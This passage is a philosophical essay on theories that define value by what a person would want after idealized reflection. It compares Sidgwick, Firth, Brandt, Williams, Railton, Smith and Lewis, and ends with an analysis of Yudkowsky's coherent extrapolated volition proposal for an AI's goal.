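# Idealizing the process of reflection in theories that define value by what we would want

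## Defining value by what a person would want after reflection

Several theories in ethics hold that what is valuable for a person is determined by what that person would want after idealized reflection. We will call them "extrapolated-preference accounts". People want things out of ignorance, haste and confusion, so defenders of these theories appeal instead to the wants a person would have with better information, a clearer head or more careful thought. Philosophers have used the idea to explain well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it, and what people have reason to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal about what a powerful AI should act on, applies the idea to humanity as a whole.

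### Why actual wants are not enough

The simplest related theory involves no reflection. Greaves and Lederman call it the "unrestricted actual-preference theory" in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016). It holds that one state of affairs is better for a person than another exactly when she prefers it, all things considered. Much of its attraction is that what is good for her doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion of her life. But people plainly do prefer things that are bad for them, for different reasons.

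Often the trouble is a false belief. Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and his belief explain why, and he acts rationally relative to that belief. Williams still thinks the man has no reason to do so. On his view, a motive gives a person no reason to act if the motive depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the act would serve it. The petrol case meets the first condition if we describe the man as wanting to drink what is in the bottle, and the second if we describe him as wanting gin. Either way, he would stop wanting to drink from the bottle if he were told what it holds, without any change in his memory, intelligence or habits of thought.

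Other defects in a person's preferences would remain however much she was told. Greaves and Lederman mention someone who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. Even if she has eaten all three hundreds of times and has nothing left to learn about them, her preferences are still circular. On the usual view, facts about what is better for her can't be circular: if ice cream is better for her than pie, and pie is better than cake, then ice cream is better than cake. So anyone who wants to work out what is good for her from her preferences must first make them consistent, which requires dropping one of the three. Any of them will do, but her favourite depends on which one is dropped. It is ice cream if she drops her preference for cake over ice cream, pie if she drops ice cream over pie, and cake if she drops pie over cake.

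She may lack a fact about herself. Williams allows that people can be ignorant of their own motives, so some apparent conflicts may be gaps in self-knowledge. For example, a woman torn between two jobs might realize, when a friend asks the right question, that she cared about only one of them all along. But Williams also describes a kind of deliberation in which someone with an irresoluble conflict among her motives considers which of them she gives the most weight. He stresses that deliberation can add motives as well as remove them. If the weights form only while she considers them, no one could have told her at the start what they were.

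### The schema, and the word "because"

Extrapolated-preference accounts share a form:

> X is valuable for A if, and because, A would want X after idealization I.

A is usually a single person, and X can be anything from a drink to a way of life. "Want" is broad. Williams counts loyalties, patterns of emotional reaction and long-term projects among a person's motives, and an extrapolated-preference theorist can do the same. Each theorist has to specify I. "A learns what is in the bottle" is enough for the petrol example, but the dessert example needs a longer specification. Value theorists use "idealization" for any such step from actual to improved reflection, while Onora O'Neill uses it more narrowly, for a description that is false of the thing described.

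Without the word "because", people who disagree about the nature of value could all accept the schema. Two philosophers can agree that a calm, well-informed person always wants what is good for her, yet disagree about why. On a tracking view, some things are good for her whether or not she wants them, and careful reflection lets her detect them. On a constitutive view, her wanting them after careful reflection is what makes them good for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, states the constitutive claim for well-being: the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for a person, and a perfect correlation between the two would not be enough.

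The choice between these views affects what a theorist may put into I. Sobel reports an example from David Enoch, a critic of idealized-desire accounts. Charging a watch's battery and cleaning its mechanism help someone who wants to know the time, because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, the repairs would not serve that purpose. A tracking theorist can defend every item in I as helping the person detect what is good for them. A good night's sleep, for example, goes in because tired people overlook what is good for them. A constitutive theorist can't say this, because on her view there is no prior fact about the person's good to overlook. She can still reply that tired people get ordinary facts wrong, such as how long a journey takes or what a contract requires. Sobel defends informed desires in a similar way, since he wants the person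 to understand accurately what each option would be like. But a constitutive theorist needs a further reason for any item in I that does more than improve that understanding.

The theorist also may not build into I a prior claim about what is objectively better for the person. Greaves and Lederman exclude any condition that depends on such a claim from "full information and rationality", and their example is the claim that a life of counting blades of grass is worthless. If I contained the clause "A sees that counting grass is a waste of time", A's idealized wants would look respectable, but a separate theory of the good would have determined them. Greaves and Lederman leave open whether the idealized person must keep the actual person's fundamental values or may acquire new ones, and they find theorists divided on this.

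### What idealization may change

Suppose Ana is committed to living near her parents, taking up a place at a conservatory abroad, and keeping her promise to run the family farm. She can live near her parents and run the farm, but she can do neither while studying abroad. To become consistent without giving up more than she must, she can give up either the conservatory or the other two commitments. Suppose also that she will discover no fact that removes the conflict: the conservatory has no branch nearby, her parents will not move, and nobody else can take on the farm.

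Someone who wants to know what Ana would choose after ideal reflection can improve that reflection in several respects:

- Conditions are the circumstances in which she reflects. Examples are accurate information about the course and the farm's accounts, a free month in which to think, and relief from relatives who telephone every evening to ask what she has decided.
- Capacities are her own powers as a reasoner. She might have a memory that retains every conversation she ever had about the farm, an imagination that can fill in forty years of either life, or the ability to notice at once when two of her beliefs do not fit together.
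- The form of deliberation is how the reflection proceeds. It includes which commitment she takes up first, by what rule she weighs a promise against a vocation, and when she may stop. (Whether she thinks alone or with others belongs here as well.)

Capacities and form together make up the process of reflection, as opposed to its conditions.

John Rawls (1951) already distinguishes a reasoner from her circumstances in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He first describes a competent moral judge as a person of normal intelligence who knows the facts of the case, keeps an open mind and can appreciate interests that she does not share. He then lists the requirements on her judgments. She must not face punishment for her verdict or stand to gain from it, and the verdict must follow a careful inquiry into the facts and a fair hearing for everyone concerned. By 1971 he had shortened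 the requirements to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls the "ability, opportunity, and desire" to decide rightly.

Rawls draws the boundaries differently from the ones above. He lists knowledge among the judge's traits, but it makes more sense to count information as a condition, because someone else can give Ana information without changing her abilities. He also lists as a requirement on judgments one that concerns the form of deliberation: the judge must not reach her verdict by consciously applying ethical principles. Rawls wants to test principles against such verdicts, and a verdict she had derived from a principle could not test it.

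In his 1951 paper, Rawls sets modest requirements for the judge's abilities, since he thinks people of ordinary intelligence can have moral insight as much as brilliant people can. He chooses the judge's traits because, he says, experience shows that people need them to come to know things. A tracking theorist can use that justification unchanged. A constitutive theorist can use the same list, but she needs a new justification for any trait she includes for more than its help in learning ordinary facts.

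Acquaintance with an option is the clearest example of something on the border between conditions and capacities. Sobel supposes that he would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it, though at present he has no desire for any. He could acquire the desire by being given a slice, which is a change of conditions, or by gaining an imagination strong enough to produce the taste unaided, which is a change of capacities. Rawls likewise accepts that someone can understand an interest either by having lived it or by experiencing it in imagination. For Ana, a change of conditions is not enough. She could learn something about student life at the conservatory from a trial term, but she cannot spend forty years as a musician and the same forty years as a farmer in order to compare them. A theorist who requires her to know both lives from the inside therefore has to give her powers that she does not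 have.

### Reflective equilibrium and the question of process

Rawls also gave the best-known description of a form of deliberation, the search for reflective equilibrium. This is a stable fit between particular judgments and general principles, which a person reaches by adjusting each to the other. She starts from considered judgments, made in circumstances suitable for moral thought, and looks for principles that would explain and extend them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, she may revise either. Ana might begin with the judgment that she ought to keep her promise about the farm, and then meet the principle that a promise made in ignorance of one's vocation does not bind. She gives up the judgment if the principle persuades her, and otherwise amends or drops the principle. In the "wide" version, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and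 against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics. The method doesn't specify how much each consideration should count. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Rawls conceded that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that her starting judgments or the course of her reflection may affect the principles she ends with. Philosophers mostly use reflective equilibrium to justify moral beliefs. If a constitutive theorist includes it in I, Ana's equilibrium would do more than justify her beliefs, because it would make certain things valuable for her.

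Idealizing a reasoner's conditions seems easier to defend than idealizing her capacities or the form of her deliberation. Few people doubt that true information is better than false or that rest is better than exhaustion, and a rested, informed Ana is recognizably the person whose life is at issue. But a reasoner with a memory and imagination far beyond any human's might have wants that have little to do with Ana's. The difficulty with idealizing the form of her deliberation is choosing which rule she should follow. She would go home to her parents and the farm if the rule were to keep as many of her commitments as possible, but she might go abroad if it were to keep whichever single commitment matters most to her. On a constitutive view, no prior fact about which life is better for Ana can decide between the two rules.

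## What ideal-preference theories ask of the person who reflects

Theorists have specified the ideal conditions for reflection in very different ways. They disagree about how much of the reasoner to change, and some change more than their own descriptions suggest.

### Foreseeing consequences and feeling them in advance

People sometimes want what they know is bad for them. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, mentions a man who drinks champagne that he knows will disagree with him, and another who takes revenge although he knows reconciliation is in his interest. More information would not help either of them. According to Sidgwick, they foresee the bad effects but don't feel them in advance, so the thought of tomorrow's headache is too weak to change what the drinker wants tonight.

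He therefore defines what is desirable for a person as what that person would desire if he thought he could get it and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. He includes the first condition because prudent people learn not to desire what they can't obtain, such as fine weather or perfect health, but don't think it any less good. He includes the second because the things people long for often turn out worse than they expected.

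Something can be exactly as pleasant as expected and still be a bad choice because of what follows it. To define a person's "good on the whole", Sidgwick first considers what the person would seek if he could foresee all the consequences of seeking it and realize them in imagination. He finds this insufficient because some ways of living change what people want. A man may settle into a life much worse than he could have had and never regret it. Sidgwick thinks this is worse than regretting it, and compares such a life to that of "a contented pig". In his final version, the person must foresee and imagine the consequences of every line of conduct open to him now, before any of them has altered his desires. Ana must therefore compare the two lives as she is now, while she still wants to play music, rather than as a farmer of sixty who has long since stopped missing it.

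Part of what Sidgwick requires is a condition that someone else could meet for the reasoner. Someone with a reliable forecast of the next forty years could read it to Ana. But the champagne drinker already has his forecast, and he lacks the ability to feel tonight what it describes. Sidgwick gives the reasoner that ability and extends it to all the consequences of all the options at a single moment, which is a very large addition to anyone's capacities.

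Sidgwick says much less about how the person gets from these imaginings to a verdict. He calls the result a "hypothetical composition of impulsive forces". Each imagined consequence attracts or repels with a certain strength, and the person's good is the object of whatever desire results. He does mention a rule that rational conduct requires equal regard for all the moments of one's experience, so a pain next year should count as much as the same pain tomorrow. But a person might imagine both pains perfectly and still mind tomorrow's more, in which case the resulting desire would break the rule.

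Sidgwick seems aware that the definition leaves something out. He grants that it is intelligible and that it uses only facts about what a person would want, with no value judgment. But he thinks it closer to common sense to treat the calm desire for one's good as carrying a dictate of reason. So he offers another definition, on which a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. This definition can include the rule of equal regard, but it no longer consists entirely of psychological facts.

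David Lewis also relies on imagination in his 1989 paper *Dispositional Theories of Value*. On his view, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, and to value a thing is to desire to desire it. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes desires them without valuing them. Conditions are ideal when a person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, so meeting them is something she does with her own mind. How much imaginative ability this takes depends on whether "possible" means possible for people as they are.

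Sobel reports that Lewis appealed to ordinary practice to support this idealization. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they trust the desire they have afterwards more than the one they had before. Enoch replies that people who thought they were detecting an independent value would do the same. Lewis's definition of valuing also settles which desires count in deliberation. When the smoker's craving conflicts with his wish to be rid of it, the wish decides. Michael Smith, as Sobel notes, argues that philosophers who trace all reasons to desires have no rationale for preferring a desire about desires to whichever desire is stronger.

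### An observer with no stake in the case

Roderick Firth's 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* analyses moral statements, not one person's good. On his analysis, to call an act right is, roughly, to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, explains the "absolutism" of Firth's title as the claim that a moral statement, unlike a sentence containing "I", does not change its meaning with the speaker. If Ana and her father disagree about whether she may break her promise, then on this analysis they disagree about how the same observer would react. So neither can settle the question by consulting an improved version of themselves.

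Firth gives the observer six traits:

- The observer knows all the non-ethical facts. The analysis would be circular if he needed to know the ethical facts as well. Firth doesn't limit him to the relevant facts, because picking those out could itself take an ethical judgment.
- He is "omnipercipient". He can imagine any fact, and the results of any possible act, as vividly as if he were perceiving them.
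- He is disinterested, in that he has no interest in particular people or things as such. He may still care about general matters, such as whether people keep their promises.
- He is dispassionate, so he never feels emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred.
- He is consistent, and reacts to the same act in the same way whenever he considers it.
- In all other respects he is a normal human being.

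Only the supply of facts looks like a condition rather than a capacity, and nobody with a human memory could take in all those facts. Firth's treatment of self-interest is more surprising. Rawls, writing a year earlier, also wanted a judge with nothing to gain from her verdict, but he could secure that by choosing which cases she judged, since an ordinary person can fairly judge a quarrel between strangers. Firth's observer is incapable of having a stake in any case. It may seem odd to call this a capacity, since it takes something away from the observer, but it changes the reasoner rather than her situation.

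Firth considered adding love and compassion to his list but decided against it. In a passage that Campbell quotes, he says that these virtues may make someone a better person without making him a better judge. He thinks that anything they add to judgment comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which he has already listed. Campbell observes that other philosophers have nevertheless described the ideal observer as benevolent. Campbell's own observer is informed, rational and benevolent, and otherwise "minimal", with the simplest psychology that can support those traits. The last item on Firth's list instead leaves the observer with an otherwise normal human psychology. The observer's reactions must come from that psychology, because knowing and vividly imagining an act does not by itself produce approval or disapproval.

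Firth describes no deliberation. The observer takes in the case and reacts, without working through it in any order or applying any rule to it. The consistency requirement rules out some patterns of reaction, but it does not specify how the observer should arrive at a reaction.

### Confronting desires with the facts

Richard Brandt came closest to describing a procedure that a person could actually follow. In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, he proposes that philosophers replace the word "good" with talk of what people rationally desire. This requires a test of desires that uses no value words, which he calls "cognitive psychotherapy". He takes from therapists only the steps in which a patient confronts facts and logic. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns that the name is misleading because Brandt does not mean any particular school of therapy.

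Suppose Ana has had a strong aversion to living on the farm since she spent a miserable winter there when she was six. Brandt's test would go as follows.

The person who reflects first separates what she dislikes for its own sake from what she dislikes because of its effects. Sennett reports an early definition of an intrinsic desire or aversion as one that would persist if the person put the probable consequences of its object out of mind. He suggests that Brandt concentrates on intrinsic desires and aversions because they are the hardest to change. Nobody doubts that facts can change a desire for something as a means.

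Ana then collects information. As Velleman (1988) notes, Brandt says the patient must consider "all available relevant information", and Brandt defines both adjectives. Information is available if it is part of the accepted science of the day, is supported by publicly accessible evidence, or is a principle of logic. It is relevant if thinking about it would affect what the person wants. Ana needs the farm's accounts, the local weather records, and what her neighbours say about their lives. Unlike Firth's observer, she does not have to know everything.

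Next she brings this information to mind repeatedly, "in a[n] ideally vivid way", and at an appropriate time. The repetition matters because Brandt thinks people acquire many of their desires through association. A child who experiences something neutral together with something unpleasant may come to dislike the neutral thing, and then whatever resembles it. Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the therapy as an attempt to change such childhood associations, partly by training people to notice differences. Ana would repeatedly picture ordinary days on the farm and remind herself how little they have in common with that winter.

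Finally, Ana checks whether she still has the aversion. It is rational if it has survived the process and irrational if it hasn't. Any new desire that the process has produced is also rational. Brandt describes four ways a desire can be mistaken: it may depend on a false belief, other people may have instilled it artificially, it may generalize from untypical examples (as Ana's aversion does), or it may owe its strength to early deprivation.

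Brandt also requires that the person not be swayed by anyone's prestige, by rewards or punishments, by evaluative language, or by artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Sennett explains that each of these could bring somebody's values into the result, and Brandt wants only facts and logic to affect it. So Ana's teacher may tell her how many graduates find work in orchestras, but may not tell her that farming would be a waste of her talent. Some of these exclusions concern the conditions of reflection, such as freedom from pressure, while the ban on evaluative language restricts the deliberation itself. The ban on induced relaxation is more unusual, since calm is one of the first conditions most people would add.

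Apart from ideal vividness, Brandt leaves the person's psychology much as it is. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes his claim that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". Brandt intends this condition to keep the test tied to reality, but Piper replies that "would" still refers to a hypothetical case.

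Brandt sets no standard for how a person ought to respond to the facts. He accepts that some desires will resist the process because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and he counts these as rational. Sennett applies the definition to a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and to an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family and his job. If no amount of vivid information would weaken their desires, those desires are rational in Brandt's sense. Sennett regards this as a serious mistake. Whether or not he is right, his examples show that Brandt's process can remove a desire but never requires the person to judge whether the desire is worth keeping. The process is also applied to desires one at a time. If Ana's wish to study music and her wish to keep her promise both survive, she has two rational desires, and the therapy does not determine which she should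 follow.

### Deliberating from one's own motives

Williams stays closer to ordinary thinking than any of these philosophers. In his later formulation, a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by a "sound deliberative route" from the motives she already has. We may correct her false beliefs, as in the petrol case, and supply relevant true ones. Both change the conditions under which she deliberates, and she needs no unusual powers. Williams says that imagination can add or remove motives, but he means the kind of imagination people already have.

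Williams says more about the form of deliberation than Sidgwick, Firth or Lewis, mostly through examples. Someone who wants an entertaining evening can work out what would make it entertaining. Someone with two aims can look for an order in which to pursue both. These methods are of little help to Ana, who would be too old for the conservatory by the time she could leave the farm, so she has to weigh her motives against each other. Williams offers no rule for weighing them because he thinks that what counts as rational deliberation is indeterminate, which sometimes makes claims about people's reasons vague.

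Williams assumes that anyone who deliberates has an interest in getting the facts and the reasoning right, so he feels free to correct mistakes in either when deciding what counts as a sound route. He sees no comparable justification for building in prudence or morality. On his view, a person who doesn't care about her health at seventy has no reason to protect it, unless sound deliberation from her other motives would lead her to care. Sidgwick's rule of equal regard for all moments would therefore be a substantive addition, which Williams would include only if the person already cared about her future.

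Michael Smith starts from much the same account of rationality in *The Moral Problem* (1994). A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. But Smith thinks Williams leaves out an important part of correct deliberation, which Smith calls systematic justification. A person looks at her particular desires and asks whether some more general desire would explain and justify them. If it would, acquiring it makes her desires more coherent and unified, and Smith holds that this makes her more rational. He models the method on reflective equilibrium, with desires in place of judgments and principles.

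For example, Ana wants to keep her promise about the farm, and she also wants to pay back a small loan that her cousin has forgotten. A general desire to be someone others can rely on would make sense of both. Once she has that desire, it may lead to further ones, or she may find that an old wish to get out of some commitment no longer fits. But she also practises every day, regrets the year she gave up lessons, and wants to hear what she could sound like with a better teacher. A general desire to make the most of her gifts would unify these just as well. Smith tells her to look for coherence and unity, but he doesn't say how to measure the unity each general desire contributes or which group of particular desires she should begin with.

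Smith also argues that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances, however different their desires were at the start. He thinks people take this for granted when they argue about reasons. If Ana's father says she has a reason to stay and her teacher denies it, they take themselves to be disagreeing about a single question. Smith explains this by saying that both are making a claim about what every fully rational person would want for someone in her position. Without convergence, he thinks, there would be no reasons of the kind they are arguing about. Williams doesn't expect convergence, because the deliberation he describes starts from each person's own motives and may well lead different people to different conclusions.

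Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, describes Smith's moral reasons as the kind that would motivate ideal agents. These agents must converge, so a set of improved people with different motives would not be enough. But converging isn't a step that anyone could take while reflecting. Ana cannot decide to converge with other people on the strength of her own reasoning, and if she changed her mind just to agree with them, the agreement would not be evidence of a reason. It is better to see convergence as a requirement on the form of deliberation, whose rules, whatever they are, must lead everyone to the same desires.

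### Asking the ideal self for advice

Defining a person's good by what her ideal self wants has a problem even if that self is described perfectly, because idealizing a person changes her, and some of what she needs depends on her not being ideal. Someone who knows everything has no wish to look anything up, but it would be a mistake to infer that encyclopedias are useless to everyone else. Robert Shope named this kind of mistake the "conditional fallacy" in 1978. A philosopher commits it by defining a fact about someone in terms of what would happen if some condition held, and overlooking that meeting the condition might change the fact.

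Smith illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Gary Watson. A man has just lost a squash match badly and is so enraged that he will hit his opponent in the face with the racket if he goes near him. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would want to walk across the court and shake hands. But if the actual player copies his ideal self and walks over, he will hit his opponent. Smith's solution is to ask what the ideal self would want the actual player to do, given that the actual player is enraged. The answer is to leave the court at once. Philosophers call theories of this kind "ideal advisor" theories because they treat the ideal self as an adviser rather than a model to imitate.

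Peter Railton had given the same answer in two 1986 papers, *Facts and Values* and *Moral Realism*, in his account of a person's good. He imagines giving someone unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers and full information about his body, psychology, history and circumstances. This improved person also makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. Railton then asks what the improved person would want his unimproved self to want or pursue if he were about to find himself in that self's position. In the squash case, the improved player knows that the real one will not be able to control his arm, and he takes this into account just as he does the size of the court.

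Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who is ill abroad and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. The improved Lonnie knows this and, whether or not he is thirsty himself, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

Changing the question in this way adds to the form of deliberation by settling whose situation the reasoner is thinking about. It also requires some concern from the adviser. A person with unlimited knowledge and imagination could know exactly what the squash player will do and not mind, since neither knowledge nor imagination guarantees that he cares about a weaker version of himself. Railton's supposition that the adviser is about to take the weaker self's place supplies a motive, at least for anyone who cares about his own future. Firth does not need this supposition, because his observer always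 reacts to acts from outside and can disapprove of an angry man's walking across the court without imagining himself as the man.

### Powers that come in with the information

Sobel describes Sidgwick, Brandt, Railton, Rawls and several others as defenders of a "full information account". These theorists take "an actual agent as she is", in Sobel's words, and improve her information about the world and about what her options would be like. This can require giving her new abilities as well as changing the conditions in which she reflects, as it does when Ana has to know what it is like to live each of two whole lives.

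Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people fully acquainted with both which they prefer. Mill's judges can be ordinary people, since many of us have tried both chess and swimming and can say which we liked more. Nobody can judge between whole lives that way. Firth and Railton openly give their reasoners extraordinary powers of imagination. Sidgwick and Lewis require the same kind of power, but they can seem to ask for less because Sidgwick introduces it as a "forecast" and Lewis as a condition. Brandt takes an intermediate position, restricting the facts to those that evidence could already support but requiring a vividness that Ana may not be able to manage. Critics such as Connie Rosati have questioned whether a person with such powers could still speak for the original person.

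Additional powers can also hide a question about the form of deliberation. Sobel compares idealized reflection to a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might control the conditions by cleansing her palate between flavours and making sure she is equally hungry each time. They might also change the order of the flavours, which is part of the form of deliberation, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. Sidgwick's reasoner realizes every outcome in imagination at once, so the question of order doesn't arise. Without that power he would have to consider one life before another, and the theorist would have to say which should come first or show that the order makes no difference.

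Even a reasoner who can imagine everything at once must still weigh one end against another. Railton's adviser makes no errors about how to achieve his ends, but that doesn't settle which end to give up when he can't achieve them all. An adviser who knew everything about both of Ana's possible lives, including how she would fare in each, would still have to decide how heavily a broken promise weighs against a vocation.

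| Account | Conditions | Capacities | Form of deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Knowledge of the consequences of every option | Imagining them all now, with feeling | Resultant desire decides; no weighing rule in the definition |
| Firth | All non-ethical facts | Unlimited vivid imagination; no personal interests or passions; consistency; otherwise normal | None described; the observer reacts |
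| Brandt | Available relevant information; no pressure, prestige or reward | Ideally vivid representation | Repeated confrontation with facts, one desire at a time; no evaluative language |
| Williams | No false beliefs; relevant true ones | Ordinary reasoning and imagination | Begins from existing motives; methods deliberately left open |
| Railton | Full information about self and circumstances | Unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers; faultless means-end reasoning | Ideal self advises actual self; weighing unstated |
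| Lewis | None apart from imaginative acquaintance | Fullest possible imaginative acquaintance | Desires about desires decide; order and weights unstated |
| Smith | No false beliefs; all relevant true ones | Ability to deliberate correctly and unify desires | Systematic justification; advice to actual self; expected convergence; weights unstated |

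## What coherent extrapolated volition asks of the process

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asks what goal people should give an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future. He proposes that the AI predict what humanity would want after idealized reflection and act on the wishes that people turn out to share. He prefers this to having the programmers write in their own moral principles, which might be wrong. The AI would need a procedure, which he calls "the dynamic", that starts from knowledge of people's minds and works out what they would want.

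Yudkowsky's simplest example resembles Williams's bottle of petrol. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B. He then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want an AI to run. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, answers to moral questions he can't yet ask, and perhaps more intelligence. If chance took his education in different directions, the resulting Freds would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of them.

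Yudkowsky describes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in "poetic terms", as what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up farther together. He adds that the AI should rely on wishes that converge and cohere, and should extrapolate and interpret them as we would want it to. The four conditions on our wishes change very different things about the people who reflect.

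### Knowing more and thinking faster

In the diamond case, knowing more changes Fred's conditions, since anyone could open box B and show him what is inside. But Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a website to which Yudkowsky contributed, expands "knowing more" to knowing everything the AI knows. Knowing that much would change people's capacities, as would Firth's requirement of complete factual knowledge.

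Thinking faster also begins as a change of conditions. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, this person would see a simpler way using three ropes and a teddy bear. The extra week is like Ana's free month. But Yudkowsky then "arbitrarily" extends the clause to thinking smarter, including whatever a mind could do with more computing power or more neurons.

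He limits this to "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes". That rules out replacing Ana's mind with an unrelated one, but it leaves many ways of improving hers. Extra neurons might improve her musical imagination, so that she could hear the performances she would one day give, or her memory for conversations, so that she recalled exactly how her father sounded when she promised to run the farm. Each change extends an ability she already has, but the two might well lead her to want opposite things. Even if both abilities are improved, someone has to decide how much to improve each.

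### Being more the people we wished we were

The next clause seems to leave such choices to the person. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says he wants to stop Steve from hurting others, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would strengthen over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

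The prediction about a less hateful Fred can't support this conclusion alone. The AI could equally weaken Fred's scruples and keep his hatred, and that Fred might be glad to see Steve dead. The reason to weaken the hatred instead is that Fred wishes he didn't hate, but doesn't wish he had no scruples. So the dynamic gives priority to what people want to want, much as Lewis does. Fred determines what sort of person he becomes, but the programmers have chosen the rule that decides which of his attitudes counts. Arbital acknowledges this difficulty, noting that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which others.

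Not everyone has a settled idea of the person they wish to be. Ana might wish both that guilt influenced her less and that she were more loyal to her family. Yudkowsky accepts that uncertainty about such a basic matter could affect "hundreds or millions of other decisions", and could make what someone would want harder to predict. In other cases the clause makes this easier to predict. Someone unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia.

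### Growing up together

The clause about growing up together concerns the form of deliberation, specifically whom people reflect with. Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to predict what each person would become after making every decision "alone in a padded cell", because real people influence each other and a prediction that left this out would be less realistic. He adds that social influences contribute to niceness.

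This further reason is awkward for a constitutive theorist, who can't choose a form of deliberation because it makes people nicer unless she already has some reason to favour niceness. Yudkowsky's answer to a related suggestion, that the AI be programmed to extrapolate compassion but not hatred, might help her. He replies that the judgment in favour of compassion came from a human mind, so the AI should work from people's ability to make such judgments. On this view, niceness matters because people wish to be nicer, though Yudkowsky admits he is guessing that most people do.

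The clause also leaves the rules of conversation open. Ana might discuss her future with her father and teacher together or separately, and she might hear from one long before the other. Yudkowsky says CEV may exclude some social influences as not worth extrapolating, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. But the AI can't exclude them until it has predicted what people would think after some set of conversations.

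### Letting people choose the process

Yudkowsky deals with this partly through the clause that tells the AI to extrapolate people as they wish. The AI first determines whether Fred wants a given desire to count, and only then what he would want an AI to do, so Fred could exclude his hatred of Steve. The clause about interpretation goes further and allows the dynamic to rewrite or replace itself. If people would prefer another way of working out what they want, or would prefer that the AI not try, the dynamic should detect that preference and follow it.

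Both clauses hand decisions about the process back to the people whose wishes the AI is extrapolating. But Yudkowsky sees that those people can't make every decision from the start. He says it makes no sense to ask which definition of "flongy", a made-up quality, you would choose if you were flongier, since nobody could tell what a flongier person was like without already having a definition. You can, however, ask which definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. The AI can then improve the person by that definition, ask again, and track how far the answers have moved from the original person.

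The programmers therefore have to write the first version. They must decide what counts as knowing more, how to model a conversation, and that Fred's views about which desires should count come before his other wishes. Yudkowsky says that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different final procedures, each stable and best by its own standard. He is prepared to accept any of them if people end up somewhere good to live. That may be reasonable for someone deciding what an AI should do, but it is harder for a constitutive theorist to accept, because two final procedures could give different answers about what is good for Ana, and nothing would determine which was correct.

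### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduces three measures of how far the AI can rely on an extrapolated wish and says he expects to replace them with something more elegant.

- Spread is the extent to which the AI can't predict what someone would want. If it can say only that there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your wish has some spread. The cause may be real randomness, missing information, or a calculation too difficult to carry out.
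- Muddle is inconsistency. You are muddled about the banana if you would reject it on getting it and complain if you didn't get it. Fred is muddled about the diamond if he refuses to consider that it might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty.
- Distance measures how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance she would need long education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance she would find the wish incomprehensible.

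A wish can have great distance but no spread. For example, the AI might be certain that a vastly improved Ana would want something that the present Ana could never understand.

Distance depends on more than how much the AI has changed someone's capacities. The hunter-gatherer might reach medium distance through schooling alone, and a small increase in Ana's memory might lead only to wishes that she would readily accept. Still, changing her capacities seems the most likely way to produce a wish that nobody could explain to her. Yudkowsky gives a comic example where our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, though it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

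He generalizes this into a rule that spread, muddle and distance should weaken the case for bringing something about much faster than they weaken the case for preventing something. An improved self's positive instructions need much stronger support than its warnings, which can count even if we don't understand the reasons for them. This is a sensible way to limit the damage if a powerful mind's wishes have little to do with ours. But someone who thinks that idealized wishes determine what is good has no obvious reason to discount an improved self's recommendations more than its warnings. The rule makes most sense if the AI may have extrapolated wrongly, or if the present person keeps some authority that her improved self lacks.

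### What happens when wishes do not cohere

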